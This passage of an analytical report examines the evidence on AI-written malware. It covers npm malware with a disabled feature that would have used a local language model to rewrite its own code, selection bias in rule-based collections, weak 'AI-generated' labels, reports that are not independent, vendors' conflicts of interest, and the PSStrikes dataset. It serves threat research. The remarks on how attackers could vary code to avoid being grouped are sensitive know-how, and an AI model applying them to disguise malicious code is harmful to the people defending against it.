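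Attackers have at least considered rewriting their malware automatically. SC Media reports on npm malware with a feature that would have used a language model on the infected computer to transform its own code, but the developers had switched it off in every sample that Socket's researchers saw. Cost is probably not the obstacle, since a fresh program for each of 789 packages would have cost between about $320 and $580 at the prices Hortea and colleagues paid. Copying may have worked well enough. If so, the ease of grouping these campaigns is weak evidence of how easily code could be grouped when attackers have a reason to vary it.

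Apps mass-produced with AI can also resemble one another. Kaye's team used to find tens of apps in an advertising-fraud campaign and now finds hundreds, because content for them has become so easy to generate. The apps look mass-produced and share technical features.

### Which files investigators see

Nearly all of this evidence comes from careless attackers. Arctic Wolf selected its 22,331 files using rules that detect signs of AI, and two rules for emoji in code account for 39% of the matches. This collection can't show how often AI-written malware has such signs, because every file was selected for having them.

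Such a collection can differ greatly from reality. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20% of attackers' 2,000 AI-written scripts still contain a telltale sign, and that 1% of 20,000 human-written scripts contain the same sign, since people use emoji too. The rules would then flag 400 AI-written scripts and 200 human-written ones. A third of the collection would be mislabelled, and 1,600 AI-written scripts would be missing from it.

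The bias also affects linking, because someone who doesn't delete a chatbot's comments probably doesn't delete build paths or hide a server's file list either. The published cases are therefore likely to overstate how often leftovers can connect a family of variants. Compiled malware adds to the problem because it has lost its comments. Kaye had not, to her knowledge, reverse-engineered any malware that a model had written in full, but she notes that disguised code makes AI involvement hard to recognise. Check Point Research asks how many other frameworks like VoidLink came from a model and left no trace of it.

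The label "AI-written" is usually an analyst's judgement, and analysts' confidence varies widely. IBM calls Slopoly "likely" AI-generated, while Schipor and colleagues call their evidence "conclusive". That evidence consists of project metadata from AI-equipped code editors and emoji in the programs' messages. The metadata shows that the developers used such an editor, but not which lines the model wrote. VoidLink's files come closest to a confirmed case.

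The reports are also not all independent. Unit 42's only family with several AI-assisted builds consists of files that Check Point Research had published 19 months earlier, and four of the sources on npm describe the same campaign.

All the companies that published these analyses sell protection against malware, and most recommend their own products in the same text. They benefit if readers believe that AI malware is a serious threat and that the right product stops it. Unit 42 states that its software raised an alert for all 12 samples on its customers' computers. But a sample had to be known as AI malware to enter the collection of 405, so the test excluded malware that everyone had missed. Some findings go against the companies' commercial interests and therefore deserve more weight, such as how few of Unit 42's samples had reached a customer.

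Researchers outside these companies can check little of this. No public dataset of confirmed AI-written variants from real attacks seems to exist. The closest is PSStrikes, a collection of real PowerShell malware with human-written descriptions. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) introduces PSStrikes and uses it to train open models, which then write new samples for testing in a sandbox. The model and prompt behind each new sample are known, but these samples come from a laboratory, and the real samples in PSStrikes are not confirmed to be AI-written.

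The companies publish cryptographic hashes that other researchers can use to look up the files on services such as VirusTotal. Check Point Research lists hashes for nine FunkSec files, enough for an outsider to measure how similar the builds are. Arctic Wolf published seven hashes for a collection of 22,331 files, far too few to test its language groups.
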